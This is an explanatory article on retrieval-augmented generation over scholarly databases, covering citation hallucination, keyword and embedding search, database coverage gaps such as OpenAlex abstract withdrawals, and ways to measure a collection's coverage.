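# Retrieval-augmented generation over scholarly databases: how it grounds answers in papers, and where it fails

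## Why a language model is given papers to read before it answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a set of documents for text relevant to a question and gives that text to a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model then uses the text to answer the question. When the documents are research papers, the answer usually includes citations, so readers can find the study behind a given sentence. Scientists, clinicians and students use these tools for tasks ranging from checking a single fact to drafting a literature review.

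### How a model answers from memory

An unaided model is a language model that answers from what it learned in training, without searching for or consulting documents. In training, a developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to similar text. To answer a question, the model computes which word fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. It generates references the same way, so it may combine a plausible surname, a plausible title and a real journal into a fabricated citation, a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

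In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek described a thesis on algebraic methods at Harvard in 2005, and Llama described one on learning and games at MIT in 2007. All three answers sound plausible for a computer scientist of his generation, but none has the correct title or the correct year, 2001.

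Their explanation is statistical. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate after its first stage of training will be, roughly, at least the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If one birthday in five appears only once, the model should get at least about one in five wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that turn up once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

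Bibliographic details are much like birthdays. A study's findings don't determine its third author or its page numbers, and an obscure paper may appear in only two reference lists, compared with thousands for a famous one. The theorem concerns an idealised kind of fact, so this is an analogy, but it fits the dissertation titles well.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce false statements, and this training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". But the tests on which developers compete discourage that answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only help the score.

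Researchers disagree about whether better training could eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how people judge the reliability of models, cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on every input. It also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, noting that a system could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and decline all others. Such a system would be of little use to someone asking about last year's trials.

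A model may also lack information about last year's trials, because its training data stops at a cutoff date. According to Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model was released on September 1, 2026, with training data that ends in June 2026. The gap is short by past standards, but it grows while the model remains in use. Anthropic does not plan to retire the model before September 2027, when its training data will be about fifteen months old. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that models may lack accurate information about anything after their cutoff.

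Retraining a model on new papers is a poor way to keep it up to date. In their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that retraining requires access to the model's parameters, which many companies do not give, that its cost grows with the data, and that it can degrade the model's existing abilities. Even when a model answers correctly from memory, it cannot point to the passage that supports the answer.

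### The method in one line

RAG leaves the model alone and changes what it reads. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, a paper presenting a RAG system for scientific literature, write the procedure as

y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question, such as how caffeine might affect short-term memory, an example Google (2025) used to introduce Scholar Labs, its search tool for research questions.

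D is the collection, meaning all the papers, abstracts or records that the system can search. OpenScholar's collection holds 45 million open-access papers.

The retriever, R, is the program that searches the collection D using the question x. It returns R(x, D), a ranked list of short blocks of text, p₁ to p_N. For the caffeine question, p₁ might come from a trial that gave students coffee before a word-list test, and p₂ from a study of tea drinkers over seventy.

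G is the generator, the language model. It takes the question and the retrieved text as input and produces a written answer, y, and a set of citations, C. Each citation (c₁, c₂, ...) corresponds to a particular passage in the retrieved list.

Tying citations to retrieved passages helps keep out invented papers. In tests from 2024, Asai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, unaided, invented most of the papers it cited. If the software accepts only citations that point into the retrieved list, and the list comes from D, an invented paper can be cited only if D contains a record of it. The tie does not prevent misattribution, which is citing a real paper for a claim it does not support. For example, the model could still cite the trial of students for a claim about pensioners.

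Retrieval also makes the model's training cutoff matter much less, because the model can cite a paper on the same day it is added to the database, without retraining.

But G keeps what it learned in training, and the formula doesn't prevent it from using that knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave the method its name, reports that its system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved text contained the correct answer. This helps in a quiz, but in a literature review it means that a sentence may come from the model's memory even though the citation beside it suggests that it came from the cited paper. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis of errors also covers models with search. When the search returns nothing useful, the model has to rely on its training again, as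 it did with the dissertation title.

### Passages, keywords and embeddings

A whole paper is hard to compare with a one-line question, so most systems split papers into passages, which are short blocks of text that the system stores and retrieves as single units. OpenScholar cuts papers into blocks of 250 words and attaches the paper's title to each, which gives about 234 million passages. Cutting at a fixed length is fast, but Tang and colleagues observe that it can split an idea across two blocks. If one block ends with "caffeine improved recall" and the next begins with "but only in participants who had slept badly", a search may well return the first without the second.

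Keyword search matches the words or subject labels in a query with those in a record. The standard scoring formula, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the query, with more points if the word is rare in the collection or recurs in the passage, and adjusts the score for the passage's length. It handles paraphrase poorly. For the query "caffeine short-term memory", a passage on coffee and digit span (a test in which people repeat back strings of numbers) may score nothing, while an article on computer memory gets points for "memory".

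Embedding search turns texts into lists of numbers and returns those closest to the query in meaning. In *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, Sunil, V and colleagues (2026) give the usual measure of closeness, which is to multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. In a simplified example, the first number might stand for "stimulants and cognition" and the second for "computing". The query might become (3, 1), the coffee passage (2, 1) and the article on computer memory (0, 3). The coffee passage scores 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 and the computing article 3×0 + 1×3 = 3, so the coffee passage ranks higher even though it shares no words with the query. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, which a model learns from data and which don't have such clear labels. Keyword search is still competitive. Tang and colleagues cite a comparison in which plain BM25 beat three popular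 embedding retrievers.

Two measures describe how well a search did. Search recall is the share of the relevant studies in the collection that the search finds, and search precision is the share of the studies it finds that are relevant. Suppose the collection holds 80 relevant studies on caffeine and memory, and a search returns 200 studies, 60 of them relevant. Recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and precision is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Returning more results tends to raise recall and lower precision.

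Recall counts only the relevant studies in the collection being searched. If 100 relevant studies exist and the collection holds 80 of them, its coverage (the share of all relevant studies that it contains) is 80%. A search that found all 80 would have perfect recall but would still miss the other 20.

### From Wikipedia to search agents

Lewis and colleagues built their system on Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, in 21 million passages of 100 words each. An embedding search picked out the top few passages for a question, and a language model of 400 million parameters, small even then, wrote the answer. In simplified form, the probability of an answer was

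p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where z runs over the retrieved passages. In words: take how relevant each passage is, multiply by how likely the answer is given that passage, and add up. With two passages weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and an answer that has probability 0.6 given the first and 0.1 given the second, the total is 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45. On a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time. A model with 11 billion parameters, answering from memory, managed 34.5%. Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the index of Wikipedia passages. Later systems mostly drop the weighted sum and put all the chosen passages in front of the model together.

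PaperQA brought the method to research papers in 2023. FutureHouse, the laboratory that developed it, describes a system that chooses among several tools, including paper search, based on the question and what it has found so far. Its successor, PaperQA2, appeared in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), which treats searching and answering as a task of many steps instead of a fixed procedure. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, in which the designer fixes the order of work beforehand, from agents, in which the model chooses while running whether to search, for what, and how often. OpenScholar, built by the non-profit institute Ai2 with the University of Washington, came out as a preprint in 2024. It was published in *Nature* in February 2026, as Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) reports, and Ai2 has since extended the approach to multi-step search.

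Commercial products developed over the same period. *Reflections on the Potential and Risks of AI for Scientific Article Writing* describes an early one, the publisher Elsevier's Scopus AI, which used a version of GPT-3.5 to write a summary paragraph with references from Elsevier's own database. Elicit now advertises a search over 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, and Undermind advertises an agent that reads hundreds of papers and follows their citations. Google opened Scholar Labs to a limited group in November 2025 and has since opened it to all logged-in users. It breaks a question into topics and relationships, searches for them, and describes how each paper it picks bears on the question. General assistants have also added scholarly search. Library Learning Space (2026) reported in April that Scite, a citation database covering more than 250 million articles, had become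 available in Claude, as it already was in ChatGPT.

A general assistant can search the open web, and some of the best-known research agents began that way. In *Scholar Labs Early Review*, Tay complains that Google's Deep Research relied mainly on the general web and did not use the company's own Scholar index. A scholarly database mostly adds better record-keeping. On the web, one trial may appear as a preprint, a journal article, a press release and a dozen news stories, which a model could easily mistake for independent findings. A database keeps records with authors, dates and usually a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. *Medea* describes a drug-discovery agent that searches two scholarly databases at once and uses titles and DOIs to remove duplicates. The records also carry citation counts, and the software documentation for *PaperQA2* lists a retraction check among the details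 it fetches for each paper. Some services also connect to a university's subscriptions, which gives them access to full texts that an ordinary web search cannot open. OpenScholar combines both approaches, pooling results from its own collection, the Semantic Scholar database and the web.

### Five places to lose a study

A relevant study can be missing from an answer, or misreported in it, for five reasons. The collection may not contain the study, or the search may miss it. The system may find it and then drop it, typically because of a top-k cut-off, which passes only the k highest-ranked results to the model. The model may receive the passage but leave it out of the answer. Or the answer may cite the study but describe it incorrectly.

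The numbers below are invented. They follow 100 relevant studies on caffeine and memory through one imaginary system.

| Step | Studies left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies in the world | 100 | |
| The collection holds | 80 | 80% |
| The search finds | 60 | 75% |
| The cut-off keeps | 15 | 25% |
| The model uses | 12 | 80% |
| The answer reports correctly | 10 | 83% |

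Four of the five steps keep three quarters or more of the studies they receive, but nine studies in ten are lost by the end, most of them at the cut-off. A better search engine would hardly help, because if it found all 80 studies and the cut-off still kept 15, the answer would still report about ten. If the cut-off let all 60 through and the later steps kept the same share as before, the answer would report 40 correctly. That share would probably fall, though, since Asai and colleagues warn that large numbers of passages, some of them irrelevant, can make even the strongest models perform worse.

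An answer based on ten studies out of 100 can still be sound, because a representative ten might well point the same way as the full set. But the answer will be skewed if studies with certain results are more likely to be left out. OpenScholar, for example, adds citation counts to its relevance scores. If highly cited papers on caffeine tend to report striking results, the studies it keeps will show a larger effect than the full set does.

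A reader who opens all twelve cited papers can catch the two that the answer misreports, but can't tell from the answer that it omits the other 88 relevant studies. To detect such omissions, someone has to run a separate search or test the system on a question whose relevant studies they already know.

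## Choosing which papers the system can search

A RAG system can't cite a paper that isn't in its collection, however good its search or its language model. Its developers choose which papers go into the collection and how much of each one the system can read. A database may hold only the title, authors and journal for some papers, and also the abstract or full text for others.

### The main databases

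Most developers start from one or more existing databases rather than collecting papers publisher by publisher. The best-known ones appear below. Open-access papers are free to read, and preprints are papers that researchers post before peer review.

| Database | What it covers | Text it offers | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | All fields; over 240 million works, including books, theses and datasets | Abstracts, with large gaps for two publishers | Free to use and reuse |
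| Semantic Scholar | All fields | Abstracts, and full text for many open-access papers | Free, with limits on some abstracts |
| Crossref | All fields; works whose publishers register DOIs with it | Abstracts for about half of recent journal articles (2024) | Free |
| Scopus | All fields; titles that pass Elsevier's selection process | Abstracts | Subscription |
| PubMed | Medicine and biology | Abstracts | Free |
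| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | Full text | Free to read; reuse rights vary |
| arXiv | Mostly physics, mathematics and computer science | Full text of preprints | Free to read; reuse rights vary |
| CORE | All fields; papers from open-access repositories and journals | Full text where the repository has it | Free to search; reuse rights vary |

The databases overlap, partly because some copy from others. In *OpenAlex*, a review for librarians, Young and Premji (2025) explain that OpenAlex takes in records from Crossref, PubMed, PubMed Central, arXiv and other repositories. It does no screening of its own. PubMed has clear standards for selecting journals, but much of what reaches OpenAlex through Crossref has passed no comparable check. A search may also return peer-review reports and librarians' web guides. OpenAlex is therefore useful for finding obscure work but does little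 to filter out bad work.

*Empowerment Through Understanding AI Research Tools and the Data that Power Them* (Baird, Bilek and Savage, 2026) reports that OpenAlex draws on more than 250,000 sources and mentions efforts to add more from the humanities, the Global South and languages other than English. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog on academic publishing, lists OpenAlex among the databases that AI search tools commonly use. A gap in OpenAlex can therefore affect several tools at once.

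New papers take time to become searchable. OpenAlex adds tens of thousands of works a day but, according to Young and Premji, refreshes the free version of its data monthly. A tool that searches its own copy of a database falls further behind until its developers update the copy.

Subject focus matters as well as size when choosing a database. *Search where you will find most* (Gusenbauer, 2022) compares 56 databases and distinguishes the number of papers a database holds on a subject from the share of the database they make up. A large number of papers matters most to someone exploring a topic who wants to miss little. A specialised database returns fewer off-topic results, which helps when a person has to screen every result.

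### What a single database misses

Systematic reviews provide the best evidence on gaps in coverage. They try to find and assess every study on a question using a stated, repeatable method. Reviewers search many sources, so their final list of studies can show what any single source would have missed.

In *Analyzing the Utility of Openalex to Identify Studies for Systematic Reviews*, Stansfield, Dehdarirad and colleagues (2025) checked OpenAlex's coverage using a project on diabetic eye screening in five countries. The reviewers had found 131 relevant records by searching 26 databases, search engines and websites. OpenAlex held 128 of them (98%). It lacked an article in a diabetes nursing journal, a report and a master's thesis.

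The project's PubMed search had found 117 of the 131 records. Reviewers who searched only PubMed would have missed the other 14, roughly one in nine, and 11 of those were in OpenAlex. PubMed's coverage may be somewhat better than this, since it could contain records that the search failed to match.

OpenAlex also held two eligible studies that none of the 26 sources had turned up. One was a report from a First Nations health commission in Quebec, and the other came from a small journal for eye-care practitioners. But the OpenAlex search returned 21,747 records, about 173 for each relevant one, while the PubMed search returned 2,854, about 24 for each relevant one.

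How much a database misses depends on the field. *Mapping large bodies of research in environmental sciences* reports that, for a project on recovering nutrients from wastewater, Scopus and OpenAlex each held most of the studies, and Web of Science, another subscription database, held somewhat fewer. Even arXiv has large gaps in physics. *Completeness and overlap in open access systems*, a 2017 paper, reports that Google Scholar had 97% of 6,094 journal papers by Nobel laureates in physics, while arXiv's coverage was about 35 to 47 percentage points lower than that of the general search engines. Physicists now post far more of their work on arXiv than they did when many of those papers appeared, so the result mostly applies to older literature.

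The choice of database also affects which languages and regions the system covers. *Geographical and disciplinary coverage of open access journals*, published in 2025, cites a comparison in which OpenAlex held more publications than Scopus, especially from regions and in languages that Scopus under-represents. The same comparison found OpenAlex less accurate about details such as authors' affiliations and document types. A filter for "journal articles from Brazil" might therefore miss relevant papers that OpenAlex holds.

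Some evidence never becomes a journal article. Two of the three records that OpenAlex lacked in the eye-screening project were grey literature, which is librarians' term for reports, theses and similar documents. For policy questions, these documents may be the main evidence on how a programme worked in practice. Trial registries, where researchers record clinical trials, list some trials whose results no journal has published. Leaving out books matters more in history or philosophy than in medicine.

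The newest work often exists only as a preprint, so a collection limited to journal articles will lack it. Adding a preprint source helps, but searches can still miss some preprints. *A comparison of preprint search aggregators* (June 2026) found that when a user restricts Google Scholar to preprint servers, it leaves out every preprint it has grouped with a later journal version, and the user can't turn this off.

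Two searches of the same literature can therefore produce different lists even when both are done well. *Artificial intelligence's contribution to biomedical literature search* (Yip, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from tests in late 2023 and early 2024 on proteins in the eye. A version of ChatGPT connected to Semantic Scholar found three relevant papers that Google, PubMed, Google Scholar and ChatGPT's own web browsing had all missed. The tool also used its own search method and a model trained on research articles, so the database may explain only part of the difference.

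### Abstracts and full text

Developers can usually get the full text of open-access papers, but subscriptions and copyright block access to most others. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), typically 50 to 55% of the published literature is open access, though the share varies by field. A collection of only open-access papers therefore lacks nearly half of the literature.

An unaided model is unlikely to fill that gap from memory, because models also seem to recall mostly open-access papers. In the same study, which checked references written by ten models, between 77% and 92% of the real papers they cited were open access. This may be because open-access papers are easier to obtain as training data.

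For closed papers, a system can usually search only the abstract. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, measured how much this limits retrieval of research on *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that biologists use to study how cells move and develop. Curators of a database on the organism write short statements about its genes and cite a paper for each. Wang and colleagues turned 1,656 of these statements into queries and checked whether a search of about 20,000 articles found the cited paper.

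A language model judged whether each cited abstract contained the evidence for the statement it was cited to support. In about a fifth of cases, the abstract did not. For example, one statement was that mutants lacking the gene *gefE* are less sensitive to a signalling chemical called DIF, but the cited abstract described the research in general terms and omitted the DIF result. The paper ranked 54th in a search of abstracts and first in a search that included full text.

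When the abstract lacked the evidence, searching abstracts put the right paper in the top 1,000 results 78% of the time, compared with 97% for searching full text. When the abstract contained at least the core of the statement, both rates were about 99%.

The order of the results also matters, because no model reads a thousand of them. Wang and colleagues scored each query 1 if the right paper came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third and so on, with zero for anything below tenth. For statements that the abstract didn't support, the average rose from 0.16 to 0.39 with full text, compared with 0.84 for statements whose details were in the abstract. Full text made the difficult papers findable, but many of them still ranked well down the list. Part of the gain may be an artifact of the test, because a paper with full text is split into many passages and each gives it another chance to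 match the query. Wang and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because the gain persisted when they included papers for which they had only abstracts.

A system can use fewer resources by searching only abstracts and letting the model open the full text of the papers it finds. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find papers that could inspire new research, includes an experiment of this kind because embedding search works poorly on long documents. Each time the agent opened a paper, it could read at most 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of a typical paper. This arrangement lets a model check details before citing a study, but the model will still miss papers whose abstracts don't bring them up in the search.

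### Publishers that have withdrawn abstracts

Two of the largest publishers have had the abstracts of their closed-access articles removed from OpenAlex, Springer Nature in November 2022 and Elsevier in November 2024. Kramer (2024), in *More open abstracts?*, estimated that the Elsevier removal would affect up to 11.5 million abstracts. Just before that removal, OpenAlex had abstracts for 83% of journal articles from 2022 to 2024, compared with 52% in Crossref, which relies on publishers to supply them.

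In September 2025, the librarian Aaron Tay reported that the share of Elsevier articles from 2022 to 2024 with an abstract in OpenAlex had fallen from around 80% to as low as 22.5%, according to a summary of his analysis by Library Learning Space.

Copyright was the stated reason for the first removal. Casey Meyer of OpenAlex wrote that most of the Springer Nature abstracts had come from an older Microsoft database and had no open licence. Meyer was replying to *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?* (Augustyn, 2023), a thread on OpenAlex's user forum. Kramer also sees a commercial motive. In 2024 Elsevier announced an AI tool that draws on abstracts, and it sold another developer the right to use abstracts from its journals.

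Crossref's *i4oa hall of fame 2023 edition* reports that Wiley, by contrast, began depositing abstracts in August 2023 and had deposited them for 77% of its current articles by the end of that year.

Stansfield and colleagues repeated their OpenAlex keyword search after the Elsevier removal. The search found 126 of the 131 eye-screening records in July 2024 and 123 in March 2025. The three missing records were still in OpenAlex, but the search no longer matched them without their abstracts. Two were in an Elsevier journal and one in a Springer journal.

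Losing three records is a small loss, and PubMed still had all three abstracts. The loss could be greater in fields that PubMed doesn't cover, such as economics or most of engineering, because they have no free backup of the same quality.

The restrictions may extend beyond OpenAlex. In another forum thread, *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (Tay and Kramer, 2024), Tay mentions that Elicit, Undermind and other tools using Semantic Scholar had begun notifying users that they couldn't display certain abstracts at the owner's request. The tools might still have been able to search those abstracts.

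Even when a record appears to have an abstract, the text may be incomplete or not an abstract at all. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, examined 10,000 English-language journal articles that OpenAlex listed as having an abstract and found defective text in 12% of them. The most common fault was too little content, such as a conclusion that left out which disease or patients it concerned. Other records held website menus, file-upload details, or text that broke off at exactly 200 characters. An embedding search will index a website menu just as it would a real abstract, making the paper almost impossible to find by subject.

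Abstracts from before 2000 were defective most often, at about 21%, compared with about 7% of those from 2020 onwards. The overall rate depends on how strict the criteria are. Two human judges working separately at first rejected 7% and 23% of the same thousand abstracts. They later agreed on common rules, which a model then applied to produce the 12% figure. Kim and colleagues consider it a lower bound because they left out uncited papers and papers in other languages, which probably have more faults.

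They also cite an earlier comparison in which 87% of OpenAlex records had an abstract, against more than 92% in Scopus and Web of Science. If both OpenAlex figures applied to the same set of papers, about 77% of them would have a usable abstract (0.87 × 0.88).

### OpenScholar's 45 million papers

OpenScholar deals with these limits by combining a collection of open-access papers with live searches of Semantic Scholar and the web. Asai and colleagues built the collection from peS2o, a set of open-access papers derived from Semantic Scholar. The third version of peS2o has 45 million papers from many fields and runs to October 2024. The system adds the full text of open-access papers it finds on the web. It can also use closed papers, but only their abstracts.

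The test results in the 2024 preprint come from the second version of the collection, not the third version with 45 million papers, because Asai and colleagues had assembled their tests and models before the third existed. The second version stops in January 2023, so it was nearly two years out of date when the preprint came out in November 2024. The live searches may have supplied some newer papers, but they return only ten results per keyword or query, and the Semantic Scholar search ranks by citation count, which puts new papers at a disadvantage.

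In an appendix to the preprint, Asai and colleagues ran the same computer science questions against both versions and plotted the publication years of the top 20 papers. With the newer version, many came from 2023 and 2024, even though the team had trained the retriever on the older one. So developers can add new papers without retraining the retriever. The team compared only publication dates and didn't test whether the newer version led to better answers.

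### The same model with different collections

Researchers measure how much the collection affects the answers by keeping the model fixed and changing what it can search. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The test used 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five sets, three from medical exams and two about research findings. For each question, the model received 32 passages from one of five collections: 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, StatPearls (about 9,300 articles for clinicians), 18 medical textbooks, Wikipedia, or all four together.

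The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall, on one set of research questions (PubMedQA) and on one set of exam questions (MMLU-Med).

| Collection | All five sets | Research questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaided model) | 60.7 | 36.0 | 72.9 |
| PubMed | 69.7 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| StatPearls | 56.6 | 30.6 | 73.8 |
| Textbooks | 57.7 | 30.4 | 75.8 |
| Wikipedia | 59.1 | 31.0 | 73.2 |
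| All four | 71.6 | 67.4 | 75.5 |

On the research questions, searching PubMed nearly doubled the model's score, while each of the other three collections lowered it below the score without retrieval. Those questions come from PubMed abstracts, so a collection without PubMed lacks the papers that answer them, and the search returns passages about something else. The exam questions cover general medical knowledge, so textbooks did best and the choice of collection mattered much less. Combining all the collections gave the best average score, which suggests that adding sources is a reasonable choice when you don't know what users will ask.

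Li and Zhu (2026), in *MRAG*, ran a similar experiment, again with GPT-3.5. On the same research questions, it scored 68.5% with a medical collection, 60.2% with the open web, 57.4% with a general collection and 36.7% unaided. The medical collection produced the highest score in both studies, but the results for general sources differed. Wikipedia lowered GPT-3.5's score in the 2024 study, while the general collection raised it in Li and Zhu's. The two teams used different instructions and search methods and gave the model different numbers of passages, any of which could explain the difference.

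Newer models seem less dependent on the collection, at least on questions of this type. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about chronic fatigue syndrome from a small, specialised knowledge base. With Grok-4.20 and a fixed search method, it answered 95.3% correctly. Removing clinical guidelines from the knowledge base lowered accuracy to 91.9%, and removing research studies instead lowered it to 94.1%.

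*CLEAR* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini answering from memory, a local collection, online search, or all three, with extra steps to settle conflicts between them. The best arrangement varied by test. On one set of exam questions, the combination scored 92.69% and a simpler arrangement scored 92.38%. *RAD* (2025), on a system for diagnosing patients, found that guidelines were the most useful single source. It also found that once several sources were in place, adding or removing one changed the average score by only about 0.2.

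A strong model has already learned much of what medical exams ask, so a collection adds little. But the model needs an outside source to answer questions about a particular recent paper. For those questions, the 31-point gain on PubMedQA is probably a better guide than the small differences on exams, even though it came from an older model. The newer experiments compare types of source, such as guidelines and studies, so they give little help to someone choosing between OpenAlex and Scopus.

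A narrow collection can also hide disagreement between sources. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, put real questions from transplant patients to a system that could search handbooks from several institutions. The answer could change with the handbook, and better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than earlier estimates. A system with only one handbook would have given a single answer, with no sign that other handbooks differed.

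### How to measure coverage

Developers can measure a collection's coverage by searching it for studies included in published systematic reviews. They can combine the included studies from several reviews close to the questions users will ask, remove duplicates, and look up each study by DOI, or by title if it has none. Uncertain matches need checking by hand. For each study, developers can note whether the collection has a record, a usable abstract and the full text.

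Suppose that three reviews of caffeine and memory include 120 different studies between them, and the lookup gives these invented results:

| The collection has | Studies | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A record | 114 | 95% |
| A usable abstract | 96 | 80% |
| The full text | 54 | 45% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% coverage of this literature. But a keyword or embedding search could match 18 of the studies only by their titles, and the model would have no access to the methods sections of more than half of the 120. With a sample of this size, the 80% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so another collection that scores 83% isn't clearly better.

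The missing studies also need checking for patterns. If most of the 18 records without abstracts are medical papers from Elsevier journals, adding PubMed may supply them. If the six absent studies are all in Japanese, the collection needs a source that covers Japanese-language papers. If the studies without full text report weaker effects than the rest, answers may overstate caffeine's effects.

The test tends to overstate a collection's coverage, because reviewers can include only the studies they managed to find and read. In the eye-screening project, another 34 records looked eligible from their titles and abstracts, but the team couldn't obtain the full text. OpenAlex held only nine of them. Including those 34 lowers its coverage from 98% to 83% (137 of 165), although some would probably have proved ineligible.

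The choice of reviews matters for the same reason. If all of them searched only PubMed, PubMed will score close to 100% even if it lacks relevant papers, so reviews that searched widely make a fairer test. Reviews also take months or years to appear, so they can't be used to check whether the collection includes last month's papers. A separate sample of recent articles, taken directly from the websites of a few relevant journals, will show how far behind the collection is.

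A search can miss most of the relevant studies even when the database contains nearly all of them. Stansfield and colleagues cite an earlier test in which OpenAlex held 97% of 860 studies from three reviews, but following citations and other links from a few known papers found 19%.

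## Searching the collection without missing relevant studies

Whether a search can miss relevant studies without harming the answer depends on the question. Almost any one or two reliable papers will show how much caffeine a cup of coffee contains. But finding out whether caffeine improves memory in older adults requires all the trials, because the ones a search misses may be the ones that found no effect.

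The World Bank's November 2026 blog post *The evidence AI leaves behind* gives the example of a ministry asking whether school meals raise attendance. The answer should rest on every trial that tested this. Lawyers who must hand over all relevant documents and patent examiners who must check all earlier inventions also need a complete search. Recall matters most in all three cases, whereas people mostly judge a chatbot on precision.

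Systematic reviews answer such questions, but slowly. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) cites estimates that a review takes 67 weeks on average to complete and publish, and that 23% need updating within two years.

### Boolean search

The search methods are easier to compare on a single query. Take the question "Does caffeine improve short-term memory in older adults?" and four invented papers:

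- "Caffeine and short-term memory in older adults", a trial whose title repeats the question's own words
- "Morning coffee and digit span in retired teachers", a trial that uses none of those words
- "Tea and alertness in nursing homes", a trial that also tested memory but reports the result only in a table near the end
- "Caffeine and short-term memory in students", which covers the wrong age group

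A perfect search would return the first three and leave out the student paper.

A Boolean search returns every record that meets a logical condition. The searcher puts OR between alternatives and AND between requirements. The query

caffeine AND "short-term memory" AND "older adults"

finds only the trial that repeats the question's words. A longer version,

(caffeine OR coffee OR tea) AND ("short-term memory" OR "digit span") AND ("older adults" OR elderly OR retired)

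adds the coffee trial and still excludes the students. It misses the tea trial, because that trial's abstract doesn't mention memory.

Language models can now draft these queries. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for systematic reviews, the model lists the concepts in a question and their synonyms, and the software joins the synonyms with OR and the concepts with AND. The model is instructed not to require an outcome or a study design unless the user asks for it. This is sensible because every AND removes records. Without the memory requirement, the caffeine query would find the tea trial, along with every other study of caffeine in old age.

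*Accelerating Clinical Evidence Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same trade-off in PubMed, where a strict query misses studies and a broad one returns more than anyone can screen by hand. Its system, TrialMind, used a language model to write queries that returned nearly all the studies included in the reviews used to test it. So even 2024 models could reach high recall this way, though a person or another program still had to screen the results.

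A Boolean search depends heavily on the searcher's list of synonyms. *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) searched a clinical trial registry for uses of AI and counted the records that matched only one search term. "Machine learning" was the only match for 784 records, "chatbot" for 197, "LLM" for 12 and "neural net" for 2. A search without "chatbot" would have missed 197 records, though some of them may have been irrelevant.

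Even a carefully developed query can miss relevant papers. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, used thirteen search expressions that were adjusted against a set of papers already known to be relevant. The search returned 126,244 records from two databases but still missed about one in seven of the known papers. Many of the missing papers had introduced basic model designs and had abstracts with no language-model vocabulary, while others avoided the field's standard terms. Such papers are hard to find because searchers can't add terms they don't know.

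### Subject labels

Some databases make searches depend less on wording by giving each record labels from a fixed list. "Cash transfer", "unconditional grant" and "social assistance payment" can all lead to one entry in the World Bank's catalogue, so a single search finds all three. PubMed has a similar list, called MeSH. A search for the MeSH labels for caffeine, short-term memory and people over 65 could find the coffee trial even if its abstract doesn't contain the word "caffeine". But MeSH has a separate label for coffee, and if the trial has that label instead of the one for caffeine, the search misses it.

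Labels also fail when none of them matches what the user wants. One user of the World Bank's search tool asked what helps households recover after natural disasters. The catalogue had labels for drought, climate change and conflict, but none for natural disasters. The software could either ignore that part of the question or use the drought label and so miss studies of floods and earthquakes.

### Why embedding search needs a cut-off

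An embedding search would probably find the coffee trial despite its different wording, but it would probably also rank the student paper near the top, because that paper matches everything except the age group. The World Bank describes the same problem with a study of tablet computers in classrooms, which an embedding search places close to a question about AI tutors. The tea trial would rank far down in a search of abstracts.

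Embedding search also has no natural cutoff between matches and non-matches. Tay (2026) explains in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?* that a record either meets a Boolean condition or doesn't, so software can count the matching records. An embedding search instead computes a distance between the query and every document. It could rank all 50 million papers in a database, so the results for a query about caffeine could include papers on volcanoes near the end of the list.

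A developer could set a minimum similarity score to exclude unrelated passages, but the same score can mean different things for different queries. *SciRet* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a small study of search methods on COVID-19 papers, measured similarity on a scale where 1 means closest. Unrelated passages scored 0.42 for queries about treatments but 0.65 for queries about biomedical terms. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore exclude unrelated passages for the treatment queries but admit them for the biomedical-term queries.

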